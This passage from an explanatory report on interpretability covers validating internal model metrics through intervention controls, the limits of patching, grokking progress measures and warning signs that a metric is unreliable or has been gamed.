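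An intervention that removes one property can damage others that share the same directions, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the model used the removed property. Removing random directions of the same size is a necessary control, as in the last row of the table. Even a good random control can't rule out every side effect, because a probe's directions may overlap with important features more often than random ones do.

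A removal that leaves behaviour unchanged is also hard to interpret. Suppose a model answers correctly if either of two features is present, and both normally are. Removing either one alone changes nothing, even though the model relies on the pair. Removal may also be incomplete, because deleting every direction a linear probe can use may leave the property readable by a nonlinear layer.

Patching results depend on what replaces the original activations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, cite studies in which changing how the input was corrupted changed which components appeared important. Components found with one sentence template also didn't always matter for paraphrases. Their alternative looks for directions shared by the gradients of many paraphrases, so finding components doesn't require designing a corrupted version of each prompt. But they still check the result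 by replacing the chosen components' activations with corrupted ones, so their evaluation still depends on how the input is corrupted.

Small samples make comparisons between methods uncertain. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) trained a probe on Minerva-7B that distinguished true from false premises with up to 77% accuracy. Intervening along the probe's direction at its best layer worked on 18 of 29 items, while an alternative based on how later activations respond to earlier ones worked on 25. The paper calls its results unequivocal, but this difference isn't significant (p = 0.118), since the alternative succeeded on 11 items where the probe's direction failed and the reverse happened on 4. At a later layer, the probe's direction worked on 14 items, significantly fewer than the alternative (p = 0.013).

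To test a metric meant to predict behaviour, the evaluator should raise and lower the measured property at the layer where the metric is calculated, using several kinds of corrupted input. If these changes move the behaviour in opposite directions, and random changes of equal size don't, the metric probably captures something the model uses.

### An internal measure that moved while accuracy stood still

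The clearest example of an internal measure that detects what accuracy misses comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and, much later, suddenly learns to generalise. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer Transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

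They worked out how the finished network calculates its answers:

1. It represents each number as an angle, 2πk/113 times the number, for five values of k that they call the key frequencies.
2. It uses trigonometric identities to obtain the sine and cosine of the combined angle for a + b.
3. It gives each possible answer c a logit that is a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five frequencies.

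All five cosines equal 1 when c is the right answer. For other values of c, they partly cancel, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

Interventions supported this account. Keeping only the parts of the logits that vary at the key frequencies reduced the test loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions that the network uses to read out the five waves raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 from random guessing.

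Nanda and colleagues then turned these interventions into two measures calculated throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain, so it falls as the general method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when the key frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network shifts from memorised answers to the general method.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
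|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Formation of the general method | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Removal of memorised answers | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the training score stayed at its ceiling and the test score stayed near the bottom of its scale. Both internal measures moved throughout that period, and the change they recorded later appeared in behaviour. Both came from a mechanism that the researchers had confirmed by intervention, which removes much of the doubt about whether the network uses what they measure.

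However, the example would not pass the whole protocol. The researchers identified the key frequencies from the finished network and applied them to earlier checkpoints, so they fixed the metric after seeing the outcome. A simpler quantity, the sum of the squared weights, also fell smoothly during the middle phase. Anyone could have tracked it without working out the mechanism, although doing so wouldn't show what the network is learning. Nanda and colleagues add that their measures can't predict when the sudden improvement will come and apply only to small networks on one task.

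A stricter test would be to take a measure developed on finished runs and use it, unchanged, to forecast when new runs will begin to generalise. The forecast would have to be more accurate than one based on the squared weights.

### What has carried over to larger models

According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), grokking is still the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. The survey adds that researchers still typically derive these measures from the mechanism at the end of training, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This requires understanding the mechanism fully enough, which took considerable manual work even for a one-layer network.

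The theory of grokking has advanced further than the measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2023 account by Varma and colleagues in which a memorising mechanism competes with a generalising one, and weight decay favours whichever needs smaller weights. The account predicted two effects that experiments then confirmed. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. In semi-grokking, the delayed improvement is only partial. Confirmed predictions of new behaviour are better evidence than a measure fitted to a finished run, but these predictions concern the same small networks.

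Grokking also occurs outside artificial arithmetic tasks, so the best measures of it don't cover every case. For large language models, researchers have general measures such as effective rank, but these aren't based on a known mechanism. They may detect a change inside the model without showing which behaviour will change next.

### Signs of a bad metric

An evaluator can rescale a layer's activations and compensate in the next layer without changing the network's outputs, so a metric that changes under this rescaling is suspect. In the fragility study, most of the apparent decline in noise tolerance disappeared after correcting for activation size. If activation size matters for the intended use, the evaluator should report it separately and check whether the metric predicts the outcome better than size alone.

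Another warning sign is that a metric fails on a new model family, particularly if its correlation with behaviour changes sign. Khandaita and Gerken report that, for image classifiers, the correlation between CKA and differences in accuracy was 0.36 for ResNet18 but −0.20 for VGG19. For representational similarity analysis, another established measure, it was 0.24 for VGG11 and −0.35 for VGG19, a deeper version of the same design. Each architecture had ten models, so some of this variation is probably due to chance. But someone who tested either measure on only one of these architectures could have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who tested it on the other.

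The last sign appears only after someone optimises the metric. If a developer selects or trains models for a higher value, the metric may rise while the validation outcome does not change. A more powerful probe can easily inflate probe accuracy in this way. Rewarding simplicity alone does not solve this, because the simplest probe gives the same answer for every input. *Pareto Probing* (2020) shows that accuracy and complexity can each be gamed, and recommends reporting the trade-off between them.

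Networks can do the same without anyone intending it. The image classifiers in the Walking Noise experiments enlarged their weights, which would have improved a raw measure of noise tolerance even though the classifiers might have been no better at handling unfamiliar images.

Optimising the metric directly is therefore a useful final test. Zeng and Wang came close to this when they trained language models for parallelism, and behaviour improved along with the metric. A fair test would also need a control group, which their experiment lacked, trained with the same labels but without optimising the metric. If both groups improved equally, the labels would explain the gain. If behaviour improved only in the group trained to optimise the metric, and the improvement held on new tasks, that would be good reason to believe the metric tracks something that matters for behaviour.
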